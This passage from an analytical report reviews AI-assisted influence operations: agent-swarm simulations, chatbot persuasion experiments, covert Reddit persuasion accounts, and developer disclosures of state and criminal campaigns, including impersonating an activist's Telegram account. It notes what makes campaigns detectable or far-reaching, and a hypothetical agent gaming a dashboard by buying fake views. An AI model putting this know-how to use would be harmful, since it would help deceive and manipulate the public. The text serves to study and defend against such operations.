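| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts, from 0 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in the posts they re-shared, from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The agents got much of the benefit of planning together from knowing who their teammates were. This matters for stored instructions because a list of friendly accounts fits in a few lines. But the extra coordination increased only re-shares, not comments or the variety of the audience.

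It also made the campaign easier to spot. The campaign agents' posts were much more alike than those of ordinary agents, whose similarity scores were between 0.61 and 0.63. Their re-shares also overlapped more than those of ordinary agents, which overlapped by only 0.11. Nobody had told the campaign agents to hide, so a careful operator's campaign might be harder to detect. The campaign also controlled one account in five, a share that no operation could reach on X or Facebook.

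Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, asked whether several coordinated accounts persuade better than one when the audience sees the same number of messages. They planned their analysis before looking at the results and ran 448 trials with seven open-weight models. In each trial, 12 agents discussed a question of platform policy for six rounds. In the trials with a hostile campaign, every agent saw one hostile post in each of the last five rounds, for a total of 60 views. The posts came from either one account or four.

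The researchers scored opinions from −3 to +3. In the four smaller models, the four accounts moved opinion 0.057 points further than the single account, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.009 to 0.125. In the three larger models, the four accounts moved it 0.040 points less than the single account, with an interval for the difference from −0.113 to 0.035. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero.

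The result suggests that a network of accounts gains its advantage mainly by reaching more people or repeating itself more often. But the experiment is a weak test of fake consensus, because each agent saw one hostile post at a time among four ordinary ones, whereas someone reading a thread might see ten fake accounts agreeing with one another.

The largest simulation has a different weakness. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, created 10,000 simulated civilians and compared their beliefs after a campaign by 1,000 AI operators with their beliefs after the same period without one. They repeated the comparison 13 times for each of two campaigns. When a civilian saw a relevant post, the software changed the civilian's belief, on a scale from 0 to 10, by this amount:

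change = p × t × u × r × λ × d × c

Here *p* is how persuasive an AI judge found the post, *t* is the civilian's trust in its source, and *u* is a weight for that civilian. Repeated views of the same post lower *r*. The belief can move at rate λ, the post's direction is *d*, and the judge's confidence is *c*.

The campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. About half the civilians had interacted with a campaign account. The size of the shifts depends heavily on an assumed value, λ, which the researchers chose before the simulation began. Doubling λ would double the effect of each post that did not push a belief to the end of the scale. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real persuasion. The simulation is better evidence that software can keep 1,000 AI operators working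 through a ten-stage campaign, from reconnaissance to evaluation.

### The forecast of swarms

Demonstrations of automated propaganda go back at least to 2023, when an anonymous developer built CounterCloud. It used language models to answer articles from Russian state media with its own articles under invented bylines. The developer did not release it on the open internet, so the project showed that software could produce the material but not how readers would react to it.

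In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe a more capable successor, the malicious AI swarm, which they define as a group of AI agents that keeps lasting identities, works towards shared goals in varied voices, adapts in real time, needs little human oversight and can operate across platforms. They warn that one adversary could run thousands of personas, test millions of small variations of a message and make a fringe opinion look like a consensus. They say platforms' design and rules will affect whether these harms happen.

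The paper uses Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter to show the limits of human labour. One per cent of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper suggests that AI could make such campaigns cheaper and faster. That would have helped the Russian operators much more if they lacked time to test and improve their messages than if the people who saw their posts already agreed with them.

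In a later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to share the work at first, with people contributing judgement, local knowledge and trusted accounts. Models handle many African languages poorly, which offers some protection but also makes propaganda in those languages harder for software to detect.

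Tests by AI developers suggest that the technical obstacles are falling quickly. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model still needed substantial human direction and could not manage personas and networks effectively by itself. By September 2026, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 was scoring close to the maximum in Anthropic's simulated campaigns. The two evaluations used different scoring, so they don't show exactly how much the models improved.

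### How close operators have come

The definition of a swarm gives a way to measure the disclosed cases against the forecast.

| Feature of a swarm | Nearest disclosed example | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | Persona records in the 2025 network | Little |
| Shared goals in varied voices | The same network's replies in several languages | Operators, rather than the agents, set the goals |
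| Adaptation in real time | Claude's choice of a response to each post | Evidence that the system revised its strategy when results were poor |
| Little human oversight | Batches of invented news in Gaibandha | Someone still had to choose topics and replace banned accounts |
| Several platforms | Facebook and X in the 2025 network | Little |

The 2026 paper has its own four-level scale: AI-assisted writing, coordinated personas, campaigns that adapt with less supervision, and swarms that change their own goals. Most disclosed operations belong on the first level. The 2025 network reached the second and showed one trait of the third, since Claude responded to what real people posted. No disclosed operation reached the fourth.

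Operators who run open-weight models might have automated their accounts further without any developer noticing, and a platform that found the accounts might struggle to tell whether a person or an agent was directing them.

In the known cases, people still decided whom to serve, whom to attack and what the campaign should say. In the MEK case, for example, a committee approved the content. People also dealt with obstacles, as when the staff negotiated after Claude refused to write parts of the Malaysian dossiers.

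The hacking operations Anthropic reported were more automated. Some ran for hours or days with minimal supervision, and one Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

One probable reason for the difference is that a hacking agent can check whether it has broken into a system, while an influence agent has to rely on likes, views and replies. These are weak evidence of whether anyone's opinion has changed, and the operation may have faked them. If the Malaysian platform had assigned an agent to raise the numbers on its dashboard, the agent could have succeeded by ordering more artificial views.

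## Live conversation and personal persuasion

An operator can learn more from a conversation than from likes and views, because the target replies and the operator can address the target's objections in the next message. Goldstein and colleagues forecast in 2023 that propagandists would use chatbots to talk to targets one at a time. Researchers have since tested such conversations on tens of thousands of people, but developers have reported only a few operators using them.

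### Arguing with a chatbot

Most of the experiments have a similar design. Researchers ask participants for their opinion on a political question, have them chat with a model instructed to change that opinion, and then ask again. Other participants chat about something unrelated. Researchers measure the effect as the difference between the two groups' later answers.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) used debates to test whether a model is more persuasive when it has personal details about its opponent. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), participants changed their views more after debating the model with these details than after debating a human. The model's advantage shrank when it had no personal details.

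*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that giving a model personal details about the person it was talking to increased persuasion much less than instructing it to rely on facts and evidence. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Details such as the person's opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, their age and party added only 0.43 points to the effect on a 100-point scale. Models instructed to rely on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible.

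The larger study is the better guide to an average political chat. But neither team gave a model years of someone's private messages or let it pose as a person the participant knew.

Chatting with GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Many of the models' factual claims were wrong, though that would not bother most operators. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that their checks rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

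Operators could get some of this persuasiveness without a hosted model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade best. Using its predictions raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the second model was trained on more than 56,000 persuasive conversations, and few operators have a comparable dataset.

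Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on voters in real elections, including the 2024 American presidential race. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, reports that the chatbots moved a candidate's opponents more than existing supporters, and that arguments about policy worked better than talk about personality. The effect was largest in a test on a Massachusetts ballot measure, where opinion moved by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale.

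### Against champion debaters

Current models persuade better than even highly skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models were still 6 points more persuasive. After the debaters practised for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them, the gap was 4.1 points.

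Models normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made a model match the debaters' length and speed, its lead over them disappeared.

In an influence operation, a model posing as a person has to write like one. An instant Telegram reply with 300 words of statistics would not seem to come from a friend. An operator's chatbot would therefore lose much of the advantage measured in these experiments. It would still argue about as well as a champion debater, and could do so in hundreds of chats at once.

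Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, chatting with the model raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The kinds of chatbot that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. An operator trying to mobilise sympathisers may therefore gain more from conversation than opinion surveys suggest.

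### How much of the effect lasts

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 10,417 people, that compared chatbots with persuasive videos, including real campaign advertisements. The chatbots and the videos were about equally persuasive. A chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that admitted to being an AI. The researchers questioned participants again five weeks after the first experiment.

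| Experiment | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | One month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Five weeks | About 38% (from 13 points to 5) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with experts, 2026 | Five to ten months | About 15% (from 12.9 points to 1.9) |

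The one-month figures agree well, although the teams used different models and topics in different countries. In the contest with experts, the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. An operator seeking votes could hold the conversations in the last week of a campaign, but one seeking a lasting change of mind would probably have to continue them.

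### From percentage points to people

A large effect on each person who talks to a chatbot can still add up to few people. A simple formula shows why:

people moved = people reached × share who keep talking × effect

Chen and colleagues measured the share who keep talking. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages, which is 0.88%. For the effect, take the 5 points that remained after five weeks, meaning that 5 more people in every 100 supported the policy. If an operator's advertisement reached 100,000 people, the result would be:

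100,000 × 0.0088 × 0.05 = 44 people

If all 100,000 had talked to the chatbot, the same effect would have moved 5,000.

An unskippable video advertisement doesn't lose viewers in this way, though many will pay little attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of a video's effect in a survey would remain in real life. The lowest answer was 1% and the median was 14%. If the effect in a survey is the same 5 points, a video shown to 100,000 people would move 50 of them on the lowest estimate and 700 on the median. The chatbot roughly matches the video only on the lowest estimate. Even that comparison favours the chatbot, because it assumes that people who click on an advertisement respond as strongly as paid survey participants.

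The formula requires an effect expressed as a number of people, but the 10.6 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025 are an average shift on a scale. Everyone could have moved a little, or a few people could have moved a lot.

### Hints from an everyday assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by a chatbot that people already use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans, who used it for ordinary tasks over eight weeks. After four weeks, it began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified version throughout, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

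The hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion shifted it by about 1 point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

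The chatbot had few openings to raise basic income and did so in only 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten users never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. A passing mention also persuaded people much less than a full argument. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the case for basic income more than twice as often as others, but they were no more persuaded. People with the persuasive version were more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

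An operator with a fake account is a stranger to the target, so they start from a worse position than this chatbot did. But the operator risks less by being blunt, because they can easily abandon an account that people no longer trust.

### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

Participants in all of these experiments knew they were in a study, but researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

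Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the archive that the forum's moderators later released, which contains 1,532 comments by 33 accounts. For each post, models wrote 16 possible replies and another model chose the best. Some replies also drew on a model's guesses about the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the user's earlier posts. At least some of the models were instructed to disregard ethics. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a personal experience.

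The researchers told the moderators about the test on 17 March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Users and moderators objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling of people who had not consented. Reddit's chief legal officer called the test "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

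The team had a serious reason to want realistic evidence. Its extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites experts' warnings that malicious actors could use generative AI to manipulate public opinion. People who know they are in an experiment may well behave differently, as later work by Velez and colleagues suggests. But the same later experiment shows that researchers can study hidden persuasion over weeks with people who have agreed to take part.

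The Reddit evidence is also weaker than the scandal might suggest. The accounts reportedly won between 6 and 12 deltas each, but from people who had asked for counterarguments. The released comments do not show which ones used personal details, so outsiders cannot tell whether profiling helped. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so the researchers were mostly testing well-chosen single replies, which operators already post, rather than conversations.

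### The activist's contacts

According to Anthropic, people linked to the MEK, the exiled Iranian opposition movement, cloned a real activist's personal Telegram account and used Claude for live political conversations with the activist's contacts. They had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to copy the writing style and told it in Persian that it was now that person. As far as Anthropic could tell, the contacts did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

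The operators also had Claude analyse 51,944 archived messages from these conversations and build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. The impersonating accounts once sent a made-up breaking news headline to more than 30 contacts at the same time.

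If the messages came from conversations with 50 people, there would be about 1,000 per person, far more than a model received about anyone in the laboratory tests of personalisation. The operators also didn't have to persuade strangers to start talking, the problem that limited Chen and colleagues' chatbot, because the activist had already built up contacts and earned their trust.

Anthropic describes an effort to recruit people inside Iran, but it does not report whether anyone joined or changed their mind, how many of the messages Claude wrote, or how much a person edited them. It rated the effort Category Two on the Breakout Scale, based on the movement's public media and supporting accounts.

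The experiments are a poor guide to this case. Claude had to sound like the activist, so it could not rely on the long, fast replies that beat the debaters. But participants in the experiments talked to strangers, and messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their study of experts. The operation could also do harm without persuading anyone, because whoever got hold of the files would have a list of Iranians with their political views and arrest records.

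In another case, which Anthropic classed as surveillance, a Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic tried to recruit people in Syria who seemed to have access to Uyghur units in the Syrian army. The operator offered to pay them for information. Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the approach was convincing, but the operator still ran the conversation. Claude refused several other requests, including one for covert interrogation.

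### The receptionist at Klub Romantis

Criminals have gone further in automating conversations. In February 2026 OpenAI described "Date Bait", a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers bought social media advertisements for a fake dating service called Klub Romantis and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, offered a menu of women and relationships, and then sent users to Telegram.

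On Telegram, human workers using ChatGPT shared the job with automated software. The receptionist persona kept flirting with the man and invited him to join a fake dating platform. It then passed him to a "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks". When the scammers judged that he had no more money to give, they blocked him.

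This division of labour probably made economic sense, because the chatbot dealt with everyone who clicked, most of whom would never pay, and people took over the few who might. The scammers also had departments for finding targets, receiving them and supervising staff, so they still needed a workforce after automating the first conversation.

OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. It concluded that the targeted advertisements, more than the AI-generated content, brought people in.

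In "False Witness", the fake law firm scam, operators most often used ChatGPT to translate their private messages with victims or to make them sound like a lawyer's. This may be the more common pattern, since it needs no software beyond the chatbot.

### Why political operators rarely do this

Running the model costs too little to deter an influence operation. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents per conversation for it. When they offered people $1 to chat, the total cost was $2.64 per conversation, nearly all of it for advertisements and gift cards. They estimated that each additional supporter cost $48 to $74, depending on how they recruited people. A scammer can earn that back from a single victim and see the money arrive, whereas a propagandist gains one supporter, who may change their mind again within months, and has no easy way to check the result.

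Finding people willing to talk is harder. Even when offered payment, fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the advertisement kept talking, and the assistant that Velez and colleagues built rarely had an opportunity to persuade people who used it every week. The operators who held conversations all had something to attract their targets. The MEK's operators used a trusted person's identity, the scammers offered sex and romance, and the Chinese recruiter offered money. The influence-as-a-service network, whose personas replied to posts on Facebook and X, reached people more easily by joining discussions that real users had already started, but these exchanges were mostly brief public replies rather than long private conversations.

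Many operators also don't need conversation, because they only want to raise a site's search ranking or fill a comment section. Contractors have to show clients results, and posts and views are easier to count than changes of mind in private chats. These reasons explain the content farms well, but not the operations that target individuals. The Chinese police who harassed dissidents, for example, wanted to frighten specific people into silence, which does not require persuading them.

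Some cases must go undetected, because investigators cannot search private chats and developers cannot see how open-weight models are used. Operators also have a reason to avoid hosted models for conversations, because a long exchange under a false identity leaves much more evidence in a developer's logs than a few generated tweets do.

But poor visibility does not easily explain what is in the logs that developers have read. In them, operators used hosted models for staff contracts, doctrine files, forged documents and plans for covert campaigns, all at least as incriminating as a chat with a voter. If these operators had wanted to hold long conversations with the public, more of them would probably have asked the same models for help. Some may have moved that work to local models, as the Chinese police unit did with its monitoring and profiling, but there is no sign that most did.

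The evidence therefore suggests that the main reason is operators' lack of access to willing listeners, followed closely by lack of need. Cheaper or more persuasive models would do little to help an operator who cannot get a reply. A stolen account with a few hundred trusting contacts would help much more, and the MEK case shows that operators can already use one.

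## Distribution and reach

Operators who write for the general public struggle to get people's attention, as do those who want private conversations. In May 2024, when OpenAI first reported on influence operations, Ben Nimmo said AI could increase operators' output and improve their translations, but they would struggle to reach people "if you don't have the distribution systems" (Michigan Public, 2024). The ratings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave to operations in 2026 mostly support him, though the rating scale makes the pattern look neater than it is.

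### Sixteen ratings

The table shows 16 Breakout Scale ratings that the two companies gave to 15 operations. "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian campaign, has two ratings because OpenAI rated its articles and its social media comments separately.

| Category | Operation | How the content travelled | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | "Dark Clark", Russian, in Latin America | A hoax that the Peruvian and Polish press reported and a politician took up | OpenAI |
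| Four | "Bogus Bylines", the articles | About a dozen online news outlets | OpenAI |
| Four | Radio Lengo Songo, Central African Republic | FM radio, local news outlets, Telegram | Anthropic |
| Four, low end | "No Bell", Russian, in Africa | African news websites | OpenAI |
| Four, low end | "Trolling Stone", Argentina | Regional news websites | OpenAI |
| Three, top end | "Fish Food", linked to the Russian network Rybar | X and Telegram accounts, many with large followings | OpenAI |
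| Three | Three Iranian state institutions | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards | Anthropic |
| Three | Invented news from Gaibandha, Bangladesh | Several YouTube, Facebook and TikTok channels | Anthropic |
| Three | Emirati campaign | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Anthropic |
| Three, low end | International Burke Institute, Russian | Its own website, social media posts, Telegram channels | OpenAI |
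| Two | "Bogus Bylines", the comments | Batches of social media comments | OpenAI |
| Two | LKM, the French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites and their X accounts | Anthropic |
| Two | Malaysian platform | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Anthropic |
| Two | People linked to the MEK | The movement's own broadcasters and accounts | Anthropic |
| One | "Tech and Tariffs", probably Chinese | Fake social media accounts | OpenAI |
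| One | Kenyan tweets | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | Anthropic |

All five ratings of Four or Five went to operations that got material into news outlets or onto the radio. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern in the 30 influence operations it has exposed since 2024, where those that placed content in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

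Some of this pattern follows from the rating scale, because a few articles on regional news sites can put an operation in Category Four, however few people read them. "No Bell" outranks "Fish Food", although Rybar's main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers and nobody has published readership figures for the articles in "No Bell". The MEK has television and satellite radio but is only in Category Two, because its material stayed within its own outlets and accounts.

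Anthropic applied Categories Two and Three inconsistently. It put the Malaysian platform in Category Two because its content appeared on several platforms without breaking out to real communities. It put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three, although it found no sign that they had reached anyone beyond the channels that carried them. By Nimmo's definitions, both appear to belong in Category Two.

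The table also omits some of the cases with the widest reach. Anthropic found that operations reached the most real people when state media carried their content, but it did not rate the four people who used Claude to write for outlets such as RT and Sputnik.

### Six tweets from one prompt

A rating describes an operation as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of the text from the effect of the account that posts it. OpenAI's data on the Rybar operation comes closer to separating them. OpenAI traced six tweets to one prompt by the operation's main user and published figures for the most-seen and least-seen of the six.

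| | Most-seen tweet | Least-seen tweet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 | About 2,630 to 1 |
| Account's followers | Over 600,000 | 827 | About 725 to 1 |
| Views per 100 followers | About 25 | About 7 | About 3.6 to 1 |

If views had risen in proportion to followers, the small account would have had about 207 views. It had 57, so the large account got more views per follower. X may have shown the large account's posts more widely, or other accounts may have shared them.

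Tweets from the same prompt did very well or very badly, so AI authorship did not determine how many people saw them. OpenAI thinks follower counts probably did, but the evidence for that is weaker because the tweets differed in wording as well as in who posted them. OpenAI also recorded the follower counts on 26 January 2026, which may have been well after the posts went up, and some followers or views may be fake. Nobody posted a human-written tweet from the same accounts, so the batch cannot show whether people would have preferred one. Figures for the other four tweets would help, since two extremes cannot show how steadily views rise with followers.

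The Chinese law enforcement unit published a lot but reached few readers. According to the ChatGPT user who edited its reports, it had published over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. This figure is probably accurate or even generous, since it reflects badly on the unit and some of the shares may have come from the unit's own thousands of accounts. The count leaves out posts with fewer than 300 shares or comments, some of which real people may have read, but it fits OpenAI's finding that most tweets in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi had no engagement.

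### Using somebody else's audience

Operators who reached many people usually did so through people or outlets that already had an audience. State broadcasters are the most direct example. The Russian-speaking operator at Radio Lengo Songo also got material onto the Central African Republic's national broadcaster, in exchange for places on a training programme that Sputnik's parent company runs for foreign journalists.

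Operations also reach audiences through accounts that already have followers. In "Fish Food", ChatGPT's output appeared on Rybar's own channels and on X and Telegram accounts with no declared link to Rybar, many with tens of thousands of followers. The accounts sometimes shared each other's material. In one batch of four Telegram posts, all generated by the operation, the second quoted the first and the fourth quoted the third. A reader who followed two of these channels might have taken them for separate sources.

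Rybar also seems to have been selling distribution. The same user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that included running X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media, and a network of amplifiers. Writing was at most a small part of the offer. Politology, the Russian network that Anthropic linked to Radio Lengo Songo, had similar priorities.

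Other operators found outlets that would publish their articles. In "No Bell", the invented scholar Manuel Godsin had a byline in South Africa's *Sunday Independent*. Some articles covered local matters, such as an accusation that the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall was using a South African subsidiary to get around export controls. An editor might run such a piece for its subject alone, and readers would see it beside the work of real journalists.

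### The International Burke Institute

Some operators build their own institution and hope that others will treat it as a source. The International Burke Institute presents itself online as an "expert community" with a street address in Israel. Its operators registered the website in February 2025 and by July 2026 had filled it with research papers, country reports and a "sovereignty index" that inflated Russia's score and marked down Western countries. The site listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts.

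In August OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely Russian, that had been promoting the institute. Their users had told the model to hide any sign in the language that they were Russian. ChatGPT did not write the articles on the site. In the sample that OpenAI checked, nearly all were copies. Some articles were credited to the wrong author, including one from the Migration Policy Institute, an American think tank, that appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

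According to Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the Council on Foreign Relations found that at least three of its current and former experts were on the list too, and none had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. The institute answered press coverage with an angry, unsigned statement that did not mention UNICEF. Meta, acting on information from OpenAI, removed related accounts and found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic sites.

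The operators used ChatGPT mainly for publicity. They had it write posts linking to the institute's articles for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and replies that typically asked real Substack users to follow the institute. One operator also generated German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels, including the "American Observer", whose profile promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

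The institute's posts got few views, but its operators' Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Twelve channels of that size would have 120,000 to 240,000 followers in total, counting people more than once if they follow several channels. The channels therefore probably contributed more to the Category Three rating than the institute did.

OpenAI and Brandt both think that what the operators built matters more than the audience they reached. This is reasonable, because a hurried reporter might cite a sovereignty index without asking who compiled it. But neither reports that anyone outside the operation had cited the index after about 18 months.

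Other false fronts have also failed to attract readers. OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025) describes a group, probably Chinese, that ran three of them, called Focus Lens News, BrightWave Media Europe and Visionary Advisory Group. The public side of its operation was rated only at the low end of Category Two. OpenAI (2025) reported that the "Stop News" group tried to appear credible by listing its Newstop Africa brand next to genuine news outlets. That operation was also rated Category Two.

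A few real people in Israel may have represented the Burke Institute at conferences and when submitting articles. OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

### "Dark Clark" and the school in Lima

In "Dark Clark", real people did most of the work of a front organization without knowing who ran it. The front, the Social Research Center, described itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. Russian operators appear to have controlled it through an invented woman called Mia Clark. They recruited local researchers to interview experts and write reports. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling it the "most complex attempt to run a front identity" the company had disrupted.

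Much of the operators' activity aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some aimed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, but also to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and Antoniuk reports that at least some of the false claims drew fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI did not name the organisation responsible but found signs of a connection to Politology.

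The operation earned its Category Five rating, the first that OpenAI had given, through a hoax rather than through the Social Research Center. According to one of the internal reports, the operators set up an email address in May 2026 that appeared to belong to Lima's regional education authority. They used it to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist who led a drive for independence before and during the Second World War. Bandera's movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, and many Poles revile him.

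NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how the hoax spread. The Peruvian outlet *Extra* reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish news site picked up the report, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI concluded that the hoax "both fed on, and fed into" old tensions between Poles and Ukrainians.

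At each step, people unconnected to the operation spread the hoax for free. The hoax did not require AI. Its success depended on choosing a subject that would offend people in Poland and finding a school that would obey an official-looking email.

A Category Five rating also gives little indication of how many people the hoax affected. The politician belonged to the far right, and the remark probably reached many people who already disliked Bandera. The operators' claims about their work are unreliable too, because OpenAI caught them taking credit for events they had not caused. *Extra*'s report and the politician's response support the rating independently of those claims.

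### "Bogus Bylines"

The Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed the same day depended much more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists from Western countries, including the United States. They used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the US and Iran and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen outlets, mostly small or medium-sized publications on international affairs. The articles date from July 2025 to October 2026 and became more frequent after the war began in 2026.

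That is about six articles a month, slightly less than one per invented journalist. A single freelancer could have written that many, so volume does not explain the campaign's results.

One of the journalists was Ervin B. Hoskins, supposedly an American freelance writer. Transparency information on X showed that his account had connected through a West Asian version of the Android app, and transparency information on Instagram placed the matching account in Iran. An editor who looked up Hoskins on either platform could have seen this.

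The byline campaign shows more about editors at some outlets than at others. According to NBC News, as cited by NPR, the UK-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. It has since taken down their author pages. Articles also appeared on the American site Daily Kos, but in a community section where anyone with an account can post without prior staff review.

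One outlet that carried the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though that doesn't show how many people read them. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. The comparison is useful because the same operators used the same AI model on the same subject but distributed the text by different routes. The route may not account for the whole gap, though, because long articles and short comments are also different kinds of writing.

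Darren Linvill of Clemson University thinks AI did more than save the Iranian operators effort, because their writing was good enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He believes an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. If he is right, "Bogus Bylines" is the clearest evidence in these cases that better writing can increase an operation's reach by persuading editors to publish it. The operators still had to write to editors under invented names and choose outlets that would not check those names.

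### Harm without an audience

Reach may be the wrong measure for some operations, because an insult can work even if only its target reads it. The Chinese unit claimed to have used 50 fake accounts against a pro-Taiwan user of X, and those accounts could have frightened that person even if no one else saw what they wrote.

Search results can do harm in a similar way. The Chinese unit also claimed to have spread false stories linking three dissidents to a sex scandal. One of the dissidents, Wang Dan, had previously faced an accusation of sexual abuse. OpenAI searched for the three names together and found matching posts on blogs, Reddit, YouTube, Tumblr and other sites, apparently starting in mid-2023. Few people will search for those names, but an employer, a journalist or an official considering an asylum claim might, and they would find the false stories.

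Recruitment can also succeed with only one reply. The people behind "VAGue Focus" described their three fronts as cover for collecting intelligence. They translated an offer of $2,000 an hour for an interview on American economic policy and other messages offering to pay for classified documents. OpenAI rated only the public side of the operation because it had too little evidence to judge the rest.

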